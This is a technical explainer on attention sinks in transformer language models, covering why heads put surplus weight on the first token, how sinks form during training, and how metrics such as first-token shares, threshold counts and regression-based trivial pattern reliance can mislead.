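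In another test, the researchers gave every head an extra slot with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. With this slot, 73% of heads had a sink on it and none had one on the first token. Adding a learned value without a key left the first-token sink almost unchanged. Heads stop putting surplus attention on a slot when doing so adds substantially to their output. When the researchers fixed the extra slot's value at increasing lengths instead of zero, the share of heads with a sink on the slot fell to 1.5% at the greatest length in one series, and 26% of heads again had one on the first token.

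Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which has the same effect as an extra token whose key and value are both zero. The model still depended on its first tokens, even though the extra token should have made them unnecessary. When the researchers dropped the first tokens from memory, perplexity was 29,214, against 28 for an ordinary model of the same size. A likely reason is that the extra token's score is always zero, so a head can move weight to it only by making all the other scores strongly negative. With a learned key, the score could vary with the query.

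A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere. A sink token is one solution, but a model can also reduce the head's output directly. Sun and colleagues found that sinks nearly disappear, without worsening perplexity, when a learned gate can do this for each head. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that the sink reflects a "structural computational necessity". The gating result suggests that models need some way to switch heads off, and that they use the sink when they don't have a better one.

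### Limiting the mixing between tokens

The idle-head explanation leaves open why so many heads are idle. Barbero and colleagues propose that deep models must limit how much their tokens' vectors mix. Each attention head averages the contents of different tokens, and repeated averaging makes the vectors alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint, which first form swirls and end up as a single colour.

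Attention can quickly make tokens' vectors nearly identical. Suppose two tokens' vectors differ by 1 and each layer closes half of the gap. After ten layers the gap is about 0.001. If most heads attend to a sink and each layer closes only a tenth of the gap, it is still 0.35 after ten layers. The residual connection also slows the mixing, because attention's output is added to each token's vector instead of replacing it.

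To make the argument precise, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change in token $i$ at the input can alter the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers. They prove an upper limit of the form

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

A path is a route for information from $i$ to $j$, with one step per layer. Each $\bar a$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, plus an extra amount when the step stays on the same token. The constant $C$ limits how much a single layer can amplify a change. Attention to the sink leaves less weight for these steps, so sinks lower the limit on how much a change in token $i$ can affect token $j$. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model changing a token also changes the weights.

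They then changed one word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how this affected the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B. The change had a limited effect with the start token in place and a much larger one without it. Removing the start token also made the attention patterns smoother. These results agree with the theory but don't isolate the mechanism it proposes, because a model that has learned to rely on the start token works badly without one, and this disruption could make it oversensitive for other reasons.

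The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, larger models do have more sinks. Barbero and colleagues tested the second prediction by training models of 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each. Models trained on only 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the length grew. All of the models reached similar prediction losses.

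In the much larger models of Sun and colleagues, however, raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens only increased the share of heads with a sink from 42% to 46%. The researchers then trained a model only on predictions that had at least about 1,000 tokens of context. This model should have had many sinks if sinks mainly prevent too much mixing in long texts, but only 13% of its heads had one. Its perplexity was the same as the standard model's, and its massive activations were ten times larger.

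Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. In their account, a head that is useful for nearby words can ignore distant text by putting its remaining weight on the first token. Barbero and colleagues suggest instead that sinks may be necessary for learning from long contexts. The two sets of experiments differ in model size, amount of training and how they varied the length, so they do not show which of these factors matters. The 7-billion-parameter result shows that a model can handle long texts well with few sinks. Over-mixing may still be one reason heads stay idle, but it does not explain all the sinks.

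### When sinks appear during training

Sinks are absent at the start of training. Gu and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models in which sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then became more common. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, delayed sinks and left fewer at the end, even when the researchers trained for more steps to compensate. Batch size, the amount of text in each step, had no effect. Sinks also failed to form when the training text was too small and the model was trained repeatedly on the same passages.

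Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, had a less regular effect. Without it, 15% of heads developed a sink. At five times the usual strength, 41% did, although prediction was slightly worse. At fifty times, the model learned badly and had practically no sinks.

The sink usually forms on the first token, but changing the training text or the task can move it. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of each training chunk with a random one, 27% of heads had a sink there, more than usual. When they randomised the first two tokens, most of the sinks moved to the second. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place throughout training, the sink formed on that token. They also trained a model that could read the first five tokens in both directions and did not have to predict them, and its sink formed somewhere among those five.

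Sinks form with or without position encoding. About 18% of heads had a sink with RoPE, 33% with learned position vectors and 20% with no position encoding. Another study, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), also attributes sinks to something other than the encoding, namely tokens that concentrate their attention on themselves and so keep their values unmixed. The causal mask alone sets the first token apart, because only the first token is always restricted to attending to itself. Sinks also formed when the window of visible tokens moved along with the text, provided the window was large enough. They formed on the first token of the whole text, not on the first token still visible in the window.

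Head size matters more. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of entries in each query and key from 8 to 128, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4% to 46%. This fits their account of the mechanism, because longer vectors leave more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

In the same series, models that trained well often had more sinks. With the design held fixed, doubling the training text from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5 and raised the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 63%. A learning rate well below the best value gave a perplexity of 11.8 and sinks in only 19% of heads. Both results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that better models attend less to the first token. The researchers describe the share of heads with a sink as an indicator of healthy optimisation, but it is unreliable, because keeping the learning rate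 high to the end of training gave more sinks and a worse model.

### What a sink token can carry

In an ordinary language model, the first token cannot attend to later tokens, so it contains no information about them. If its value vector is not small, it can still supply every position with the same fixed content. That would resemble the broadcasting heads that Fesser and colleagues found in image transformers, where tokens can attend in both directions. A full stop that acts as a sink later in a text can also gather information from everything before it.

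*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade et al., 2026) builds on recent work suggesting that sink tokens can carry global information. While the model reads the prompt, the method lifts the causal mask for the start token in a single layer, so that this token can attend to the entire prompt. Later tokens then attend to a start token that contains a kind of summary. On four tests with images and text, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 78.6% accuracy with this method, which needs no further training, and 77.3% when prompted to reason step by step.

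The change also weakened the sink and shifted attention towards the words and images of the prompt. The idle-head explanation would predict this, because a token that carries a lot of information is a poor place for a head to put attention it doesn't need. The experiment shows that heads can use information placed in a sink token, but not that start tokens carry such information in unmodified models.

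### Sinks in other kinds of model

Diffusion language models start from a sequence of blank placeholders and fill them in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. Every token can attend to every other, so no token is restricted to attending to itself, and none has a permanent advantage as a sink. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that sinks still form in these models, often on placeholders, and move as the text fills in. In the model LLaDA, the average value vector had a length of 2.4 at sink tokens and 7.6 at other tokens.

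The researchers then added a permanent extra token that every other token could attend to but which could attend only to itself. In a model with half a billion parameters, accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning rose from 35% to 49%, and most other scores also improved. The gains were smaller in a larger model. The extra token helped about as much at the end of the sequence as at the beginning. Evidently, a useful sink must be visible to all tokens and have little content, and under a causal mask the first token is usually the one that meets both conditions.

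A similar concentration on the first token occurs in models without attention. State-space models such as Mamba read a text in order and carry a running summary from token to token. Their computation can be written as a table of how much each token draws on every earlier one, but unlike attention weights, the entries can be negative and do not have to sum to one. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) prove that in a simplified model the vectors of nearly all later tokens move, layer by layer, towards the line on which the first token's vector lies. They also found that concentration on the first token increases with depth in a real model, Falcon-Mamba-7B.

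The sum-to-one rule cannot be the cause in Mamba. The effect may also be reversed, because the Mamba theory holds that the first token makes the other tokens more alike, while Barbero and colleagues describe a sink that keeps them distinct. Heavy dependence on the first token can therefore look similar in two kinds of model but have different causes and effects.

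## Measuring the share of attention weight

The simplest scores for trivial patterns use nothing but the attention weights. To score a head, a researcher picks out the cells of the attention matrix where the pattern has 1s and averages the head's weights in those cells. For a text of $n$ tokens, the average weights on the first token, the previous token and the token itself are

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{i1} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,i-1} \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ii}$$

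The sum for the previous token starts at the second row because the first token has no previous token. Each average is 1 for a head that follows the pattern exactly. The averages don't depend on the value vectors, so a head can score 0.9 and still add almost nothing to the residual stream.

### Shares in short and long texts

Take the invented syntactic head for "Could humans live on Mars some day?", whose weights follow grammatical relations. Its average weight is 1.9/7 = 0.27 on the first word, 2.3/6 = 0.38 on the previous word and 1.8/7 = 0.26 on the word itself. In total, 64% of its weight lies in cells that belong to at least one of the three trivial patterns. (The three averages don't add up to this figure because the patterns overlap in the top corner of the matrix.)

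These numbers mean little without a baseline. A head with no preference would spread its weight evenly, and an even spread over $n$ tokens gives each of them $1/n$. Under the causal mask, the token at position $i$ can see only $i$ tokens and gives each of them $1/i$. Averaging over all rows gives these shares for a head that spreads its weight evenly:

| Tokens in the text | First token | Previous token | Token itself | Any of the three |
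|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 27% | 37% | 75% |
| 64 | 7.4% | 5.9% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

In a seven-word sentence, a head that spread its attention evenly over the visible tokens would put more weight on the first, previous and current tokens than the syntactic head does. Most of that weight comes from the first three rows of the attention matrix, where no other tokens are visible. A high share in a short sentence is therefore weak evidence that a head prefers these positions, and two models' shares can be compared only on texts of the same length.

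### Early measurements in BERT and translation models

Several current measures date from 2019, when the models studied were small and many had no causal mask. In BERT, one of these models, developed by Google, every token can attend to every other. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) averaged the attention weights of BERT's 144 heads over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads gave more than half of their weight to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Most heads gave little to the current token.

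The separator, a special token that marks the end of each paragraph, received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. It occurs twice in a passage of 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it 2/128, or about 1.6%. The separators gave more than 90% of their own weight to themselves and each other, so they could not have gathered much information about the passage for other heads to read. Clark and colleagues suggested instead that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. In support of this, they calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators would hardly alter BERT's output. Later studies gave the same role to the first token.

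To separate grammar from position, the same study measured how often each head put a word's largest weight on a grammatically related word, and compared this with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. One head linked direct objects to their verbs in 87% of cases, while the best fixed-distance rule was right in 40%. For nouns that modify another noun, like "Mars" in "Mars rover", the best head scored 70.4% and always picking the next word scored 70.2%, so the head's score is no evidence that it responds to grammar.

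In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. They called an attention head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token.

This rule depends on which weight is largest, not on how large it is, so it can disagree with the average share. A head that always gives 0.3 to the previous token and 0.1 to each of seven others meets the rule with an average share of only 0.3. A head that gives 0.95 to the previous token in 85% of cases and nothing in the rest fails the rule, even though its average share is 0.81. The disagreement hardly mattered in the translation models, because the average largest weight was above 0.8 in every positional head. It could matter a lot in a model with more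 diffuse heads.

A third approach was to sort attention matrices by their appearance. Kovaleva and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, used five classes:

- vertical stripes, from attention to special tokens and punctuation
- diagonals, from attention to the previous or next token
- stripes and diagonals together
- blocks, from even attention over a whole sentence
- everything else, which they called heterogeneous

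They labelled about 400 matrices by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.86 out of 1. Between 32% and 61% of the matrices were heterogeneous, depending on the task.

The study treats this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could carry linguistic information. Prasanna and colleagues (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, adopted the same limit for "non-trivial linguistic information". Gao and colleagues called the patterns themselves trivial three years later. The limit holds only if the other four classes carry no such information, but a previous-token head that joins the pieces of a split word would count as diagonal, which is one of those four. Prasanna and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.015) between whether a head had a heterogeneous pattern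 and whether it was among those that best survived their pruning of BERT. Many of the important heads were diagonal.

### GPT-2 and the first token

GPT-2 has a causal mask, like nearly all current language models, and its large shares of attention weight go to the first token. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured the smallest version on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. To find the share for any set of cells in the attention matrix, they add up the weights in those cells over all texts and divide by the total weight.

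Vig and Belinkov found that the first token received 57% of all attention. The sentences averaged about 28 tokens, and an even spread over a text of that length would give the first token about 14%. The share varied widely between heads. It was low for heads in the earliest layers and above 97% for some others. Vig and Belinkov called attention to the first token "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of their analysis as uninformative.

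They also proposed a score that does not require anyone to choose a pattern beforehand. A trivial pattern is by definition the same for every text, so they measured how much each weight varies between texts:

$$V = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \left| a_{ij}(x) - \bar a_{ij} \right|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $a_{ij}(x)$ is the weight in text $x$ and $\bar a_{ij}$ is its average over all texts. A score of 0 means that the head has the same attention matrix for every text. The score can therefore also reveal a head that always attends two tokens back or spreads its weight evenly, which $F$, $P$ and $S$ can miss. The researchers computed the score from only the first ten tokens of each sentence. They had also left out the first token, so for a head that gives 97% of its weight to that token, the score describes only the other 3%.

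The sharp previous-token head in the fifth layer had the lowest variability, 0.004, making it the most positional head in the model by this measure. It also had the highest score for attention between grammatically related words, 0.42. This is consistent with attending by position, because 42% of neighbouring tokens in these sentences were grammatically related. A high share of attention on the previous token is therefore evidence that a head does not select for grammatical relations, but not that it ignores them.

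Later work on GPT-2 also measured how often the first token receives the largest weight. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters, the first token receives 52% of all attention. It had the largest weight in 76% of all combinations of a head and a reading token.

The second figure is higher because a token can be the top choice with a small weight if all the other weights are smaller. If a head gives 0.2 of its weight to the first token and 0.1 to each of eight others, the first token is the top choice. In a smaller GPT-2 model that Kaul and colleagues trained briefly, the first token was the top choice in 33% of cases but had only 17% of the weight. A head can also give the first token a large share without ever making it the top choice, for example by always giving it 0.45 and the previous token 0.55.

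Vig and Belinkov's 57% for the smallest GPT-2 comes from single sentences from Wikipedia, and Kaul and colleagues' 52% for GPT-2 Medium comes from a large collection of web pages. The different texts could easily explain the five-point gap, so these figures don't show that the larger model attends less to the first token.

### Counting heads above a threshold

An average over a whole model doesn't distinguish a few heads that attend to the first token almost exclusively from many heads that do so moderately. Gu and colleagues therefore count heads. For each head they compute the average weight that the token at position $k$ receives from itself and all later tokens:

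$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{n} a_{ik}$$

The sink metric is the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each,

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left[\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For the first token, $\alpha_1$ is the same as $F$. Replacing $\alpha_k$ with $P$ or $S$ gives the corresponding count of previous-token or same-token heads, and the four heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT are a count of this kind with a threshold of 0.5.

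Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They found that the metric tends to fall as texts get longer, and falls faster when the threshold is high. They chose 0.3 because it is strict enough to be meaningful and keeps the metric fairly insensitive to length, and they fixed the length at 64 tokens for their comparisons. Later studies, including *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, use the same formula.

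The length matters partly because the average includes the first token's weight on itself, which is always 1. If $s$ is the average weight that the first token receives from the later tokens, then

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1 + (n-1)\,s}{n}$$

Suppose two heads both have $s = 0.28$, one measured on a sentence of 10 tokens and the other on a passage of 64. Then $\alpha_1 = (1 + 9 \times 0.28)/10 = 0.35$ for the first head and $\alpha_1 = (1 + 63 \times 0.28)/64 = 0.29$ for the second. With a threshold of 0.3, only the first head has a sink, although later tokens give the first token the same average weight in both. In texts of nine tokens or fewer, a head that spreads its weight evenly also passes the threshold.

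*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to keep models safe during further training, avoids this problem by leaving out the sink's weight on itself. Here the sink is the token that receives the most attention from all other tokens, added up over all heads. A head's "sink value" is the average weight that the other tokens give to the sink. If the sink is the first token, the sink value is $s$, which is 0.28 for both heads in the example.

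Another weakness of the sink value is that it understates sinks that come later in the text. It averages over all other tokens, including earlier ones that cannot attend to the sink because of the causal mask. If a full stop at position 33 of 64 receives a weight of 0.6 from each of the 31 tokens after it, its sink value is 31 × 0.6/63 = 0.30, half the weight those tokens give it. The formula of Gu and colleagues avoids this by dividing only by the number of tokens that can attend to the sink.

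Some researchers don't use a threshold. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* scores each head by its average weight on the start token, and also compares whole layers on this score. Whether a measure uses a threshold can change the outcome of a comparison. For example, a model with four heads whose first-token shares are all 0.28 has the same average as one whose heads have shares of 0.91, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07. At a threshold of 0.3, however, the first model has no heads with a sink and the second has one. If every share in the first model rose by 0.03, all four of its heads would count as having a sink.

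Results for real models also depend heavily on the threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94% of heads have shares above 0.3, while Barbero and colleagues found that 46% have shares above 0.8. The two studies used different texts, but most of the gap probably comes from heads with shares between the two thresholds.

The share of attention that goes to the start token is different from the share of heads with a strong sink, but the two are easily confused. Barbero and colleagues give a figure of about 80% for both in the largest Llama 3.1 model. By their exact count, 78% of heads put more than 0.8 of their attention on the start token. That count alone would be compatible with any average share of attention from about 63% to 96%.

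The formulas also assume that a head's weights are positive and sum to one. Sigmoid attention weights don't have to sum to one, so Gu and colleagues divided each weight by the total of its row before counting heads with a sink. Their figure of 0.4% of heads describes these rescaled weights. Nguyen and colleagues applied the formula for $\alpha_1$ to Mamba models, whose tables can contain negative entries. They counted channels, the separate streams of numbers within a layer, instead of heads, and estimated the result from 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. Since the rows of these tables don't have to sum to one, $\alpha_1$ is not a share here, and the percentages are not comparable with those for transformers.

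### The start token and the choice of layers

Researchers can exclude the start token from the measurement by deleting its column from the attention matrix after the model has run, or by running the model without the token.

Deleting the start token's column and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one leaves the model unchanged but can change the scores a great deal. If "live" gives 0.80 of its weight to the start token and 0.10 to the previous word, "humans", the weight on "humans" rises from 0.10 to 0.50. In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) object to the common practice of leaving out special tokens. They argue that if attention to these tokens matters when the model makes a prediction, conclusions drawn only from the attention between words are not warranted.

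Running a model without a start token changes what it computes. Peng and colleagues ran four models this way on web texts of up to 64 tokens and measured the share of heads with a sink on the first token, using a threshold of 0.3.

| Model | All layers, with start token | All layers, without | From the third layer, with start token | From the third layer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 89% | 95% | 95% |
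| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 79% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87% | 2% | 88% | 2% |

In the Llama models, the start token affects the share of heads with a sink only in the first two layers. Averaged over all layers, this effect looks like a small, general weakening. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the figures imply that without the start token, the share drops from about 68% to almost none in the first two layers and hardly changes in the other 30.

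Mistral's sinks depend almost entirely on the start token. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which each token could attend only to a limited stretch of the preceding text. In longer texts the start token soon fell outside that stretch, so the model never learned to form a sink on the first position regardless of which token was there.

Removing the start token affected prediction differently too. It raised the loss of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.66 to 2.79 but slightly lowered Mistral's, from 2.44 to 2.39. In the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed start token, removing it also eliminated the sinks but nearly tripled the loss. First-token attention can therefore collapse while predictions get slightly better or much worse, depending on how the model was trained.

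### Averages over texts

Most published shares are averages over many texts. Gu and colleagues compared 17 kinds of text and found that the kind of text had a negligible effect on the share of heads with a sink, but individual heads can change while that share stays the same. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is inactive on Wikipedia articles but active on computer code. If its first-token share were 0.9 on articles and 0.1 on code, it would average 0.5 over an even mixture of the two and count as a head with a sink, although it would have no sink on code.

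## Measuring reliance by regression on a fixed pattern

A share of attention weight describes one pattern in one head, so the three patterns give 96 shares for a layer with 32 heads. Trivial pattern reliance is a single number for the whole layer. Gao and colleagues mark the cells of the attention matrix that belong to the three patterns and use a linear regression to measure how closely the marks and the attention weights are related. In their 2023 and 2025 studies, they run this regression in opposite directions, which can produce very different scores. For an invented layer described below, the two versions give 0.02 and 0.79.

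### What R squared measures

A linear regression predicts one list of numbers from one or more others. It multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds a constant, and chooses these values to make the total squared error as small as possible. If $y_c$ is the true value in cell $c$, $\hat y_c$ the predicted value and $\bar y$ the average of all the true values, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar y)^2}$$

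The denominator is the squared error from predicting the average for every cell. An R squared of 0 means the regression does no better than this, and 1 means it predicts every cell exactly.

Suppose that the regression has to predict a head's attention weights from a single table of ones and zeros. It can make only two different predictions: the average weight of the marked cells, $\bar a_1$, and the average weight of the others, $\bar a_0$. R squared is then

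$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

where $p$ is the share of cells with a mark and $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is the variance of the weights, their average squared distance from their mean. A head scores high if the two averages are far apart and the weights within each group are similar.

Regression has an advantage over adding up shares because it accounts for how many cells the trivial patterns cover. The invented syntactic head for "Could humans live on Mars some day?" puts 64% of its weight in cells that belong to a trivial pattern, but those cells also make up 64% (18 of 28) of the cells at or below the diagonal. The average weight is therefore 0.25 both inside and outside the trivial patterns, so R squared is 0.

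### The 2023 procedure

The sentences come from five short English articles on science and technology and have about ten words on average. For each model, Gao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on each sentence alone and collect the attention weights.
2. Merge the pieces of split words.
3. Delete the start token.
4. Write the lower triangle of the attention matrix as one long list, which removes the cells that the causal mask sets to zero.
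5. Make lists of the same length with a 1 for each cell that belongs to a trivial pattern and a 0 for every other cell.
6. Fit a linear regression that predicts the attention weights from the marks, and record R squared for each layer.

Step 2 sums the weights to a word's pieces and averages the weights from them, so each word's weights still sum to one, but they no longer do after step 3. When comparing models with readers, the researchers did not rescale the remaining weights because they wanted to preserve the size of those weights relative to the start token's weight. They describe the processing for the trivial patterns as similar, so those weights were probably not rescaled either. If the start token receives 0.80 of a word's attention, the weights left in that word's row would then sum to 0.20.

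The paper calls the marks "matrices" and "independent variables". The plurals suggest a separate table for each pattern, but they could also refer to one table per sentence. The lower triangle presumably includes the diagonal, since a word's attention to itself appears nowhere else, but the paper doesn't say so. It also doesn't say whether each sentence has its own regression, or how it gets one score from the heads of a layer.

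### A ten-word example

With one combined table, the marks for a sentence of ten words are:

```
word 1     1
word 2     1 1
word 3     1 1 1
word 4     1 0 1 1
word 5     1 0 0 1 1
word 6     1 0 0 0 1 1
word 7     1 0 0 0 0 1 1
word 8     1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
word 9     1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
word 10    1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
```

The triangle has 55 cells, and 27 of them contain a 1. In general, a sentence of $n$ words has $n(n+1)/2$ cells. The first-word and same-word patterns cover $n$ cells each, and the previous-word pattern covers $n-1$. Two cells each belong to two patterns, so $3n-3$ cells contain a 1.

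Suppose a head attends only to the previous word, except that the first word, which has no previous word, attends to itself. The head's matrix contains ten ones and 45 zeros, and all the ones are in marked cells. The regression does not distinguish the three patterns, so it predicts the same weight, 10/27 or 0.37, for every marked cell. This is too low for the ten cells that receive all the attention and too high for the other 17. The squared errors add up to 6.30, compared with 8.18 for predicting the average everywhere, so R squared is 1 − 6.30/8.18 = 0.23.

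A head whose attention is entirely trivial therefore gets a low score. A head that divides each word's attention equally among the marked cells in its row scores 0.80. This score is below 1 because the first two rows have fewer than three marked cells, so the weights there are larger.

A head that spreads its weight evenly over all the visible words scores 0.12, although it prefers no position. This happens because every cell in the first three rows is marked and the weights in these short rows are large, so the average weight is 0.23 in marked cells and 0.13 in the others.

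The details that the 2023 paper leaves open change these results considerably:

| Where the head attends | One combined table | Three separate tables | One table, no diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all visible words | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| First word only | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Previous word only | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| The word itself only | 0.23 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Equally to all marked cells in the row | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

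With three tables, the regression can give each pattern its own coefficient, so a head that follows a single pattern scores close to 1. The previous-word head scores 0.90 rather than 1 because the first word has to attend to itself. If the diagonal is excluded, a same-word head has no weight left to predict, so calculating R squared would require dividing by zero.

The score also has no sign, because the formula squares the difference between the two averages. A head that avoids the marked cells wherever possible must still attend to them in the first three rows, where every available cell is marked, but from the fourth row on it spreads all its weight over the unmarked cells. Its R squared on the combined table is 0.10, almost the same as the 0.12 of the head that attends evenly. Only the coefficient, which is negative for the avoiding head, distinguishes the two, and neither study reports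 coefficients.

The score also depends on sentence length. With five words, 12 of the 15 cells are marked, and the score hardly separates the previous-word head (0.13) from the evenly attending head (0.08). With 20 words, only 57 of 210 cells are marked, and the two heads score 0.28 and 0.12. On a combined table, the score of a head that follows one pattern approaches one third as sentences get longer, but never reaches it. In the sentences that Gao and colleagues used, about half of all cells are marked, so many weights that reflect grammar or meaning inevitably fall in them.

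### The 2025 procedure

In the revised study, Gao and colleagues reversed the direction of the regression. They made one combined table for each sentence and used the weights of a layer's heads to predict the marks. For each cell $c$, the predicted mark is

$$\hat m_c = b_0 + \sum_h b_h\, a^h_c$$

where $a^h_c$ is the weight of head $h$ in that cell and $b_h$ is the head's coefficient. They then averaged the scores over the model's layers.

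They also replaced ordinary regression with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. It minimises

$$\sum_c (m_c - \hat m_c)^2 + \lambda \sum_h b_h^2$$

The penalty discourages the regression from combining many similar heads with large positive and negative coefficients. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 1 for its regressions on eye movements but gives no value for those on the trivial patterns. In an earlier version, *Scaling, but not instruction tuning, increases large language models’ alignment* (2024), Gao, Ma and colleagues explain that they kept this default to make the model simple and easier to interpret.

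The 2025 paper states that there is one table per sentence, and its wording suggests but does not state that each sentence also has its own regression. It mentions leaving out the diagonal only for the comparisons with eye movements and brain activity. In the instructions for the public code, *Increasing Human-Model Alignment*, RiverGao names no script for the trivial-pattern regression. The instructions do list an optional step that computes "residues" of the attention weights, which may be related, since the study subtracts the trivial patterns from the attention matrices before comparing them with human data.

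With one head, one table and no penalty, the direction makes no difference, because R squared is simply the square of the correlation between the two lists. With several heads it can make a very large difference. Imagine a layer with three heads, one for each trivial pattern. If the marks predict the weights, each head scores 0.23 on the combined table, and so does the layer if its score is the average over heads. If the heads predict the marks, the regression can add the three patterns together and nearly reproduce the table. R squared is then 0.79 without a penalty. (Averaging the three attention matrices first and then predicting the result from the marks gives a similar score, 0.78.)

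If the layer gains 29 heads that attend by content and whose weights are uncorrelated with the marks, the average score in the 2023 direction falls from 0.23 to 0.02, because the patterns now account for very little of what the layer's heads do. The score in the 2025 direction can't fall below 0.79, because the regression can give the new heads coefficients of zero and use only the original three.

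The 2023 score therefore measures how well the trivial patterns describe the attention weights, while the 2025 score measures how well a combination of heads can reproduce the trivial patterns. "Reliance" fits the 2023 score better, because a layer can have a high 2025 score even if nearly all its heads attend by content, as long as a few follow the patterns.

The ridge penalty lowers the score by different amounts for different heads. In the ten-word example with a penalty of 1, the previous-word head's score stays at 0.23, while the score of the head that divides its weight among the marked cells drops from 0.80 to 0.73. The second head's weights are smaller, so predicting marks of 1 requires a larger coefficient, which the penalty shrinks.

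### More heads, better fit

The 2025 direction also favours layers with many heads, because each head adds a predictor to the regression. Adding a predictor to an ordinary regression can't lower the in-sample R squared (the R squared on the data used for fitting) and usually raises it, even if the predictor matches the data only by chance.

Samuel Nastase, one of the study's referees, raised this problem in the published *Peer Review File*. Nastase had shown with random numbers that in-sample R squared rises steadily with the number of predictors, and that a ridge penalty hardly helps. The standard remedy is to fit the regression on some sentences and test it on others. Nastase also asked whether the researchers fitted one regression to all sentences together or one to each sentence, since regressions on short sentences would be especially prone to overfitting.

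These comments concerned the regressions on eye movements and brain activity. Applying them to trivial pattern reliance is an inference, but the same conditions seem to hold. Each head is also a predictor in that regression, and the paper describes no test of the reliance scores on held-out sentences. For the brain data, the researchers followed the referee's suggestion, fitting the regression on 133 sentences and testing it on the other 15.

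A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If the predictors are random numbers, an ordinary regression with $k$ predictors and $N$ cells has an expected R squared of

$$\frac{k}{N-1}$$

as long as $k$ is smaller than $N$. For one ten-word sentence with 55 cells, this gives:

| Model | Heads per layer | Expected R squared from random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 20 | 0.37 |
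| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA 30B | 52 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA 65B | 64 | 1.00 |

The largest model has more heads than the sentence has cells, so an ordinary regression could reproduce any table of marks perfectly. These figures don't estimate the bias in the published scores, because attention weights are not random numbers and a ridge penalty prevents a perfect fit. The effect of a penalty of 1 depends on the size of the predictors. Attention weights are small, so the penalty may restrain this regression more than Nastase's demonstration suggests.

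Fitting one regression to all 148 sentences would almost remove the problem. The sentences have 7,388 cells in total, excluding the diagonal, so 64 random predictors would give an expected R squared of only 0.009. Gao and colleagues did pool the sentences for their eye-movement regressions. In those regressions, they also tested control models with randomised weights and found no significant difference between these models' scores.

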